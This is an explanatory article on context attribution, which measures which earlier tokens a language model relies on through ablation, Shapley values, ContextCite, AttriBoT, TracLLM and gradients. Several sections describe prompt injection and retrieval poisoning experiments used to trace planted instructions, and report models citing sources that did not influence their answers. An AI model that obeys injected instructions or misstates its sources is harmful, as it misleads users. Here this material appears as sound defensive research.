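# Measuring which earlier tokens a language model relies on and where context is lost

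## What it means to rely on an earlier token

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. Each prediction can draw on every token already in the context, which consists of the prompt, any accompanying documents, and the text generated so far. Context attribution scores each part of that context by how much it contributed to a given output. For example, a developer might want to know whether an invented name in a summary came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words, and a safety researcher might want to know which part of a prompt triggered a harmful answer.

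Researchers also study whether the model's internal state still carries the context at a later step, which requires different measurements. The state can hold a trace of the prompt that doesn't affect the next word, so finding that trace does not show that the output depends on it. Long contexts make both reliance and retention harder to measure. Many leading models now accept roughly 256,000 tokens or more, according to *You don't need long context* (2026). *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes how a coding agent's context fills up with the task, the conversation, commands and tool results.

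### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts in detail. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector at each position. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

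A layer makes two kinds of addition. Its feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Its attention block brings in material from earlier positions, and it is the only route by which one token's information can reach another token's hidden state. Attention runs in several parallel units, called heads. At position $i$, a head computes a weighted sum over all positions $j$ up to and including $i$:

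$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $W$ is a matrix the model learned in training, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. Each weight depends on how well the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$ match, according to a rule the model also learned.

A head's attention weights add up to one, so a growing context leaves less weight for any fixed part of it. This is called attention dilution. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 100-token prompt would get half the weight after 100 generated tokens and a tenth after 900. Trained heads usually spread their weight very unevenly, and many put a lot of it on an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives much attention but carries little content. A large weight is therefore weak evidence that a token's content matters.

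A small attention weight is also weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on a token, because the token's information can reach a position by relay. After the first layer, later tokens contain some information from earlier ones, and the position can get it by attending to them. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment that blocks part of this route by stopping the surrounding tokens from attending to a name. The position that writes the answer can still attend to everything. The model then often refers to the right entity in the wrong words. In one case, when the surrounding tokens could not attend to "Nobel", it gave the person's name as "Mouse".

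After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and these make up the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

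$$P(\text{response}) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens generated before it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes generation a Markov chain whose state is the text currently in the window. Given that text, the rest of the past doesn't affect which token is drawn next. A token that has left the window can still matter, but only through its effect on what the model wrote.

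### Visible tokens without effect

A token inside the context window may have no effect on the model's output. The simplest check is ablation, which means removing or masking part of the context to see what changes. If the probability of the output stays the same, Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the token had no influence on it.

By this standard, models do not rely on much of an ordinary prompt. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that, in human-written prompts averaging 39 tokens, an average of 61% of the tokens could be deleted without changing the continuation. In 95% of the prompts, some of the last ten tokens were deletable, so distance does not explain the result. The same pattern holds for sentences in longer contexts. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement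 by at least a factor of two. For Llama-3-8B, 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant sentences in a news summarization task and at most 6 in question answering, where some contexts had hundreds of sentences.

A reader also cannot guess which tokens matter. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced a model's accuracy on one causal reasoning query from 100% to about zero. A person solving the same problem would hardly notice the change.

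Users worry most about models losing their instructions. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks at the outset that every reply begin with the letter r. An unmodified model complied in turn 1 and failed in turns 4 and 10. This single conversation cannot show whether the model lost the instruction or just failed to follow it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) provides weaker evidence from a larger sample. One instruction from a system prompt was still in the context window twenty turns later, but it appeared in none of 1,705 blocks of the model's visible reasoning. The author acknowledges that an instruction can shape behavior without appearing in the stated reasoning, so ablation would be a better test.

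However, the models tested in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) retained key facts and instructions through hundreds of noisy turns, although the task was easier because the conversations repeated the core facts or kept them present throughout. Loss of effect should therefore be measured case by case. It also differs from deletion. Many agent systems shorten old material to save space, and the model can't use what was removed.

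Hidden states almost always retain information about earlier tokens, so finding that information there is a very weak test of whether the model relies on those tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere, and random initialization followed by gradient descent has zero probability of reaching weights where it is zero. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found two prompts with the same hidden state.

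So in the strict sense a transformer never loses its prompt while the prompt is in the window, but the difference between the states that two prompts produce can become tiny. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions, but finds that the worst-case separation can shrink substantially with longer contexts and with coarse rounding of the model's numbers. A difference that an outsider could recover also may not lie in the directions that the model uses for prediction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) treats this gap between recovery and use as an open problem. Useful claims about whether a state "carries" the context are therefore about how far the trace stands out from other variation, or how much it changes the next-token distribution.

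### Two places where a prompt can survive

Once a model starts generating text, information about the prompt can be in that text, which anyone can read, or in the hidden states. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) calls these the exterior and the interior, and counts only the interior as the network's memory.

Comparing a model's hidden states after different prompts can confuse reliance on the prompt with reliance on the text generated since. Suppose a researcher gives a model two prompts, lets it write 500 tokens after each, and compares the hidden states at the end. The states will differ, but so will the two texts, and the difference in states may simply reflect the most recent words. A model with no usable trace of its prompt would produce the same result.

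Teacher forcing removes the ambiguity by feeding the model the same fixed text after both prompts, in place of its own output. The researcher then compares the two runs word by word. Any difference must come from the prompts, either directly or indirectly through the hidden states of the shared text. Xiang uses continuations written by people who had seen neither prompt, and calls the remaining difference between hidden states the prompt offset.

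The same method works on output probabilities. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed each poem back under two other prompts and recorded the probability of every token. The probabilities changed by 0.010 on average when the new prompt was a reworded request for the poem, and by 0.034 when it was a request to rate the poem. Since the poem's words were identical, only the prompt could account for this gap, which was widest at the start and narrowed as the poem went on. Four other models showed a similar early gap, but in two of them, gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it had not closed by the end of the poem.

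Teacher forcing hides any effect the prompt has through the text the model generates. Xiang also let models write freely and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a short window of generated text alone, which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still detect the prompt's language, with accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.84 for Pythia-160m, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet under teacher forcing on Pythia-160m, the hidden-state trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a one-word change. A French prompt, for example, probably makes the first few tokens more likely to be French, and every later token then follows text that is already French. The classifier results come from three hand-written scenes and small models, but the mechanism is plausible, and it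 means that a prompt can shape an entire response while having almost no direct effect on each late token.

### What an attribution claim has to fix

Any attribution score depends on several choices, including whether to hold the generated text constant, and researchers often publish scores without stating these choices. In *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen (2026) proposes stating them with every attribution claim. In Nguyen's example, a model is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". The earlier tokens "Le chien est" are highly informative for predicting the next word, "noir", but an explanation of that word's meaning should identify "black". An attribution method can give either result, depending on how the user sets it up.

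A contract in Nguyen's sense names the output to explain, the parts of the context eligible for credit, what stays fixed, and the model score whose changes the method divides up. It also names the generation process, since some models refine a whole passage in stages and do not write from left to right. For models that do write from left to right, he describes three common settings:

| Setting | Output explained | Eligible for credit | Held constant | Score |
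|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | One token | Prompt and generated text before it | Nothing | Log-probability of the token |
| Prompt-conditioned | One token | Prompt only | Generated text before it | Log-probability of the token |
| Span-level | A generated passage | Prompt only | The generated passage | Log-probability of the passage |

Holding text constant here means that it stays in the model's input but cannot receive credit. People can draw wrong conclusions when they compute scores under one setting and interpret them as if they came from another. The developer with the invented name in a summary, for example, wants to know what in the source document led to that name. A local next-token analysis may give most of the credit to the words just before the name and little to the document. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from this that the document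 played no part, since the scores only measure what helped predict the next token.

He measured how much the choices matter on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, using 120 factual questions with answers of at most 16 tokens. He used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the local setting, the model's own generated words received 29% of the credit, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. Formatting tokens received the other 36%, much of which went to an attention sink. Making the generated words ineligible for credit also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and only about half of the top five stayed the same.

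Even the choice of score changed how the earlier tokens ranked. Attributing a token's logit, its probability or its log probability gave rankings that correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62, although all three scores describe the same token in the same run. These figures come from a single method and very short answers, so the exact values may not carry over to long responses, but they do show that two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

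The framework gives no rule for choosing a contract, and each contract misses some kinds of reliance. For example, the word "French" in a translation request may lead the model to begin its answer with "Le chien est". If the generated text is held constant, "French" may then get little credit for the next word, "noir", because the preceding words already show that the answer is in French.

Some methods score the whole next-token distribution instead of a single token, using entropy and KL divergence from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average log ratio of each token's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, weighted by the first. It is zero only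 if the distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes the result. Both quantities are measured in bits or nats, depending on the base of the logarithm. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, for example, uses KL divergence to measure how much information the model loses when some tokens are masked.

### Causes and supporting sources

"Attribution" also has an everyday meaning, closer to citation. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) separated the two senses in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source supports a statement. A contributive source helped cause the model to produce it. The contributive sources they had in mind were training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to context. If a model misreads a sentence in the context and states something false as a result, that sentence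 is a contributive source even though nothing in the context supports the statement. Conversely, a document in the context can support an answer without contributing to it, if the model answered from in-weight knowledge, which it learned in training and can use without the context.

A model can cite a document that did not influence its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement, and notes that systems that supply models with documents generally assume it did. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this assumption in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in The Dark Knight and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave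 the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead.

On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of citations moved in this way, compared with about 3% on a set of web pages. Khan and Bhuyan interpret this as the rate of unfaithful citation. The experiment more directly shows that a little matching wording can redirect a citation. It does not establish which passage, if any, produced the answer.

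Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the cause more directly. They chose a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the model again. If the model still gave the original value, they concluded that the claim came from knowledge stored in its weights. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify. In the four larger models, at least 89% of those claims still had a citation. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying these claims.

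The rate depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model might follow a passage that gives a believable date but fall back on its training when the date looks absurd. In that case, the original answer may have come from the passage, and the edit changed the reliance it was meant to reveal.

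## Removing parts of the context and watching the output change

Leave-one-out attribution uses ablation to score each unit of the context, where a unit can be a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. The researcher keeps the response that the model originally wrote, deletes one unit, and has the model compute how probable that same response is now. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a unit $s_i$ as the drop in log-probability:

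$$\text{score}_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Here $R$ is the response, $Q$ is the question and $C$ is the rest of the context. A score of 0.7 means deleting the unit roughly halved the probability of the response. A negative score means the response became more likely. The response stays fixed, so the score does not show what the model would have written without the unit.

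The main drawback is the amount of computation. A context with $n$ units needs $n+1$ forward passes (runs of the model over a text), one with everything present and one for each deletion. In one question-answering dataset that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the average context had 166 sentences and the longest had 872, so scoring a single response against the longest would take 873 passes.

### Facts that appear twice

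Leave-one-out measures what a unit adds when everything else is already there, so it can make important information look unimportant when the context repeats it. Suppose two sentences state the same fact. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 with both sentences, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.10 with neither. Each sentence gets a score of only 0.02, the drop from deleting it alone, although together they raise the probability by 0.80.

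The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, avoids this. It starts from an empty context, adds the units one by one, and records how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. It then averages these gains over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(\text{units before } i, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{units before } i) \big]$$

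where $v$ is the probability of the response given a set of units. With two sentences there are two orders. A sentence that arrives first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.88, a gain of 0.78. If it arrives second, the gain is 0.02. The average is 0.40 for each sentence, and the two values add up to the full 0.80. (With log-probabilities, leave-one-out would give 0.02 and the Shapley value 1.10, so the pattern is the same.)

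Shapley values have a blind spot of their own. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the example of a model that has to work out whether Alice is taller than Charlie. One sentence says that Alice is taller than Bob, and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Here the model needs both. If the probability of the right answer is 0.90 with both sentences and 0.10 otherwise, the Shapley value of each is again 0.40:

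| | Either sentence is enough | Both sentences are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability with one | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Probability with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A developer therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of 0.40 whether deleting the sentence would change the output. The leave-one-out score measures that change, but only when no other sentence is deleted.

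Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, think that repetition should get no credit. Their method, RISE, scores each unit by the information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides. They argue that spreading credit over copies makes it look as if several independent sources were necessary, and that an attacker could exploit this by repeating an injected instruction. But their formula gives two exact duplicates a score of zero each, which conflicts with their own example, where two people give a walker the same directions and the explanation is supposed to credit mainly the first.

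Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of units, and 100 sentences have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Researchers usually estimate the values by adding units in randomly sampled orders, but each order still takes about $n$ forward passes for $n$ units. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which passages to drop from a prompt, found leave-one-out less accurate but reasonable on a small computing budget.

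### Estimating many deletions from a few runs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to need far fewer passes than there are sentences. It works by deleting many sentences at once:

1. ContextCite creates random versions of the context, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
2. The model computes the probability $p$ of the original response for each version.
3. ContextCite converts each probability to log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, because a straight-line model could otherwise predict probabilities below zero or above one.
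4. It fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

In this model $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero, so it can work with fewer versions than sentences if only a few sentences matter. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of versions needed grows roughly as $k \log d$. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about January weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Using 32 versions, ContextCite gave weights of 58.1 and 33.9 to two sentences about temperature. The next highest weight was 3.06.

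In the original 2024 tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, using up to 1,000 examples from each. They deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the response's probability fell. Even with only 32 versions of the context, ContextCite matched or beat rankings from attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. It also helped find malicious instructions hidden in documents, ranking the hidden instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In two smaller tests on Phi-3-mini, with about 20 attacks each, it ranked the instruction first 90% and 85% of the time.

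The weights are only as good as the linear fit, which varies between examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted predicted against actual log-odds for randomly chosen examples. The rank correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 for 16 news summaries and from 0.37 to 0.96 for 16 questions answered from Wikipedia articles.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that linearity fails when many sentences repeat the same information, and the two-sentence example supports this. The best linear fit to its log-odds predicts probabilities of 0.23 with neither sentence, 0.73 with one and 0.96 with both, but the true values are 0.10, 0.88 and 0.90. More copies make the problem worse. If five sentences state the same fact and any one is enough, a given copy makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in one random version out of 16. Each copy then gets about a sixteenth of the total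 effect, compared with a fifth under the Shapley value.

The method also works less well on long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied it to conversations with AI agents (median length 77 sentences), using 64 versions of each. The fit returned only a few nonzero weights, which *Tokengeist* attributes to having fewer versions than sentences. This shortage is harmless when a response depends on two or three sentences, but matters more when it draws on many turns of the conversation.

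Liu and colleagues took a different approach with AttriBoT. They kept the leave-one-out score as the target and looked for cheaper ways to approximate it. AttriBoT combines several shortcuts:

- **Caching.** Deleting a sentence doesn't affect the model's computation for the text before it, so the software can reuse that part. In theory this saves about half the work. In practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster.
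- **Working from paragraphs down to sentences.** AttriBoT deletes whole paragraphs first. It keeps the highest-scoring ones, perhaps two out of ten, and then scores only the sentences in those.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes the probability of the large model's response. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several documents, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.
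- **Pruning with the smaller model.** The small model discards unpromising sentences and the large model scores the rest. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept only its top ten, these included 85% of the sentences that stood out for the large model.

Liu and colleagues tested these shortcuts in 2024 on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using three question-answering datasets. Together, the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the response. With similar compute, AttriBoT identified the sentences most important to the large model better than the other methods they tried, including ContextCite. The comparison somewhat favors AttriBoT because it treats leave-one-out scores as correct, and only AttriBoT is designed to approximate them. Even a perfect approximation of leave-one-out would give each of two duplicate sentences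 a score of 0.02.

AttriBoT's shortcuts have no accuracy guarantee. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present a method that does, and the number of model evaluations it needs does not grow with the length of the context. They assign each unit a number from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed) and implement it by gradually masking the attention that the unit receives. The log-probability of the response is then a smooth function of these numbers. A single backward pass gives its gradient, which is the effect of a very small change in each number.

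Removing a unit is a large change, so the gradient alone can be far off in predicting its effect. The algorithm estimates the missing curvature terms by evaluating the function along random directions that vary all the units at once. It then computes the exact score for the few units whose estimates look least certain. To get every score within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations. Liaw and colleagues proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

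The guarantee holds only if the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, a condition called stability. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt on Llama-3.2-1B, and the estimated terms did shrink over the four orders measured. The prompt had 12 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. They computed that passage's score exactly and used the new method for the other 11. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that deleting 12 passages one by one may be faster. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass, so the method would save computation, if at all, only with much longer contexts.

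### Tracing planted text in long documents

Wang and colleagues built TracLLM to find the source of a bad answer in a long context. They cite Google's AI search summaries, which suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the retrieved pages included a joke comment from Reddit. TracLLM looks for the $K$ passages that contributed most to the answer (five by default). It divides the context into a small number of groups and estimates a Shapley value for each. It keeps the $K$ groups with the highest values, splits each in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage. The number of model calls grows with the logarithm of the number of passages.

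Wang and colleagues also changed how the scores are calculated. A passage's gain can be large in some orders and close to zero in others, so TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of each passage's gains. In the two-sentence example, this would raise each score from 0.40 to about 0.78, and the scores would no longer add up to the total effect. TracLLM also runs the search with leave-one-out and with a single-passage test, which measures how probable the response is when one passage is the only context. Each passage gets the highest of its three scores.

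To test the method on Llama-3.1-8B, they took 100 documents from each of three datasets, with average lengths of about 10,600 to 18,400 words. At five random places in each document, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and they divided the text into 100-word passages. In a separate test, they added five passages supporting a false answer to the database from which the system retrieved 50 passages per question. Each method then flagged five passages as suspect. The table gives the share of flagged passages that contained planted text, and the time per response, for one dataset from each test.

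| Method | Hidden instructions (MuSiQue): precision | Seconds | False passages (Natural Questions): precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 sampled orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 versions | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Single-passage test | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out does badly because deleting one copy of the instruction leaves four others in place. The experiment therefore mostly tests how methods handle repetition, and leave-one-out would probably do better on ordinary documents. The single-passage test matches TracLLM on the hidden instructions with about a hundredth of the computation, since each planted instruction works on its own.

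The single-passage test performs poorly when an attack needs two passages. In another experiment, one passage stated that Bob's favorite phrase was "No idea" and a different one told the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, the single-passage test found 14% of the planted passages and TracLLM found 95%. Ordinary Shapley sampling also works well given enough time, so TracLLM's advantage over it is mainly speed. With 20 sampled orders, Shapley sampling reached a precision of 0.95 on MuSiQue but took 1,876 seconds per response.

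Wang and colleagues deleted the five passages TracLLM had flagged in each document, which confirmed that those passages had caused the bad answers. With three hidden instructions per document, the attack succeeded on 77% of the MuSiQue questions before the deletion and 3% after it.

### Shapley values without rerunning the model

Scoring individual tokens takes much more computation than scoring sentences, because a context has many more tokens. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. They store each token in the context with a vector representing the words before it in its sentence. To explain a token in the response, they turn the question and the response so far into the same kind of vector and look up the most similar stored vectors. The predictor then guesses the token stored with the nearest one.

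The Shapley value of a context token measures how much its stored entry helps a nearest-neighbor predictor guess the token that the model wrote. For this kind of predictor, a known algorithm computes exact Shapley values quickly, without sampling random orderings of the tokens. Xiao and colleagues retrieve the ten nearest entries but use only the closest one to make the prediction.

The scores are therefore exact, but they describe the predictor, not the language model. The predictor can only copy, so a context token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the response token. In Nguyen's translation example, "black" could get no credit for "noir".

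The experiments suggest that TokenShapley is better at finding text that supports an output than text that caused it. On QuoteSum, where people marked the source passage for each key phrase, it identified the right passage for 92.5% of 1,319 examples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares hidden states. On questions from Natural Questions with human-labeled answer passages, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.417, about the same as ContextCite's 0.412. For news summaries, Xiao and colleagues deleted the sentences that each method had picked. The log-probability of the Llama model's summary fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley's choices and by 1.38 for those of ContextCite with 64 versions of the context. They note that ContextCite directly optimizes this measure, but the deletion test is the only one of the three that checks what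 the model's output depends on.

### Lengthening the context one token at a time

All of these methods cut holes in a text. Context length probing instead starts with only the most recent token and extends the context backward, one token at a time, while tracking the prediction. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, compare the whole next-token distribution at each length with the distribution for the longest context:

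$$D_c = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{longest}} \,\|\, P_c\big)$$

$P_c$ is the model's distribution given only the last $c$ tokens, so $D_c$ measures how much information the shorter context loses. The score of the token added at length $c$ is the reduction $D_{c-1} - D_c$. In one passage from a novel, an owl swoops through a dining room window, and a character later turns out to be afraid of "birds". When GPT-J predicted "birds", adding "owl" and "swoop" to the context gave some of the largest reductions.

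Cífka and Liutkus applied the method to GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using eight documents with 20,672 tokens in total and contexts of up to 1,023 tokens. Most of the improvement in prediction came as the context grew from about 8 to 256 tokens. Names were an exception because predictions of them kept improving as the context grew. They were the hardest words to predict with short contexts, but with more than 162 tokens of context, GPT-J predicted them better than common nouns. These models are small and old, so the 256-token figure is weak evidence of how far back a current model reaches.

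The score measures how adding a token to the text that follows it changes the prediction. It uses a single order of adding tokens, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders. If two sentences state the same fact, the one nearer the prediction gets almost all the credit. In the earlier example, the nearer sentence scores 0.78 in probability and the other scores 0.02. A low score for a distant token may therefore mean only that later text repeats its content. Some scores are negative because adding a token can move the prediction further from its final form.

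The computation is manageable because a single run of the model gives a prediction at every position in its window. For a document of $N$ tokens, $N$ runs over overlapping windows cover all positions and all context lengths.

### Unnatural inputs and the size of a unit

Cutting text from the start does little harm to the input because, as Cífka and Liutkus note, developers usually train models on chunks that begin at arbitrary points in a document. Deleting text from the middle, however, can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. If the model's answer then changes, the deleted sentence's score includes the effect of this change in meaning.

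Some researchers avoid gaps by replacing text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations substitute a neutral baseline token, which keeps the input length stable. It also describes ReAgent, which swaps each token for plausible alternatives. *Tokengeist* leaves the text in place and stops the model from attending to it. *Noiser* (2025) argues that even small substitutions can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on, and instead adds limited noise to the tokens' input vectors.

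These procedures measure different things. Replacing text with a plausible alternative adds new information, which can change the output in ways that deletion would not. Adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to a slightly blurred token, which may differ from the effect of losing the token entirely. If two removal methods give different results for a sentence, the cause may be what each method put in its place.

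The scores also depend on the size of the unit deleted. Deleting larger units leaves text that reads more naturally, but it doesn't show which sentence mattered. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found that a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so the choice of unit made little difference there. Redundant sentences would break this relationship. If the two duplicate sentences from the earlier example were in the same paragraph, their scores would sum to 0.04, but deleting the paragraph would lower the probability by 0.80. A search that goes from paragraphs to sentences would pick the right paragraph but then score both sentences as unimportant.

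### How common duplicated facts are

Real documents contain enough repetition for this to matter. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables, where human annotators had marked the location of the evidence. For 19.5% of the questions in the main sample, another part of the document stated the same fact. The share was higher for financial reports, at 14 of 26 questions. An AI model did most of the annotation of these repeats, and a check by two human reviewers suggested it had missed some. The true overall share may be closer to 30%, although that correction rests on only 15 questions.

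Yuan and colleagues then tested four models on questions that each model had answered correctly and whose evidence appeared in more than one place. They masked the marked location in one run and every known copy in another. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the marked location was masked but became wrong when every known copy was masked. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of its 32 questions correctly with the marked location masked, but only 53% with all known copies masked. Someone who tested one location at a time would have wrongly concluded that many of these answers did not depend on the document. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect was large in all four models.

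Masking every copy at once partly solves this problem, provided that someone can find the copies. In three of the models, masking the copies that software found closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking all known copies. Answers that stay the same even when all known copies are masked may come from undetected copies, guesses or knowledge stored in the model's weights. Deletion scores are poor at separating these cases. Abbas and colleagues used leave-one-out to classify claims as coming from the context or from the model's training. It scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

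Masking all the copies of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact. But as Yuan and colleagues point out, if two passages state the same fact, masking either one or both cannot show which passage the model used.

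## Gradients and curvature as measures of influence

Scoring tokens by deletion takes a new run of the model for each deletion. Gradients give a score for every token from one forward pass and one backward pass, which works back from the output to the input. They use the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Nobody can change a word by one percent, but a researcher can change its embedding by a tiny amount and see how the output responds. If $f$ is the output score to explain, such as a logit, and $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the gradient $g_t = \partial f / \partial x_t$ predicts the effect of a small change $\delta$:

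$$f(x_t + \delta) \approx f(x_t) + g_t \cdot \delta$$

The gradient is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, often thousands, so it has to be reduced to one number. One option is its length, which measures how strongly the score responds to the most effective small change. Another is gradient times input, $g_t \cdot x_t$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to debugging a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. The product is also a rough estimate of the effect of deleting the embedding. Replacing the embedding with zeros changes it by $\delta = -x_t$, so the predicted drop in the score is $g_t \cdot x_t$.

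### Zero gradient, real effect

The prediction can fail badly because replacing a whole embedding is not a small change. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

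A confident language model creates the same problem. Suppose it gives a token a probability of 0.999, and removing one sentence would lower the log-odds by 10. The probability would fall to about 0.04. But the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.01, because the probability curve is nearly flat at 0.999. Taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability avoids this flat region, although there can be others inside the network.

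Repeating a fact also makes the output less sensitive to each copy. Suppose two sentences state the same fact. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the first and second sentences, respectively, are present and 0 otherwise, and let the output be $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, so either sentence alone makes the output 1. When both are present, the gradient with respect to each is zero. Leave-one-out also gives both a score of zero.

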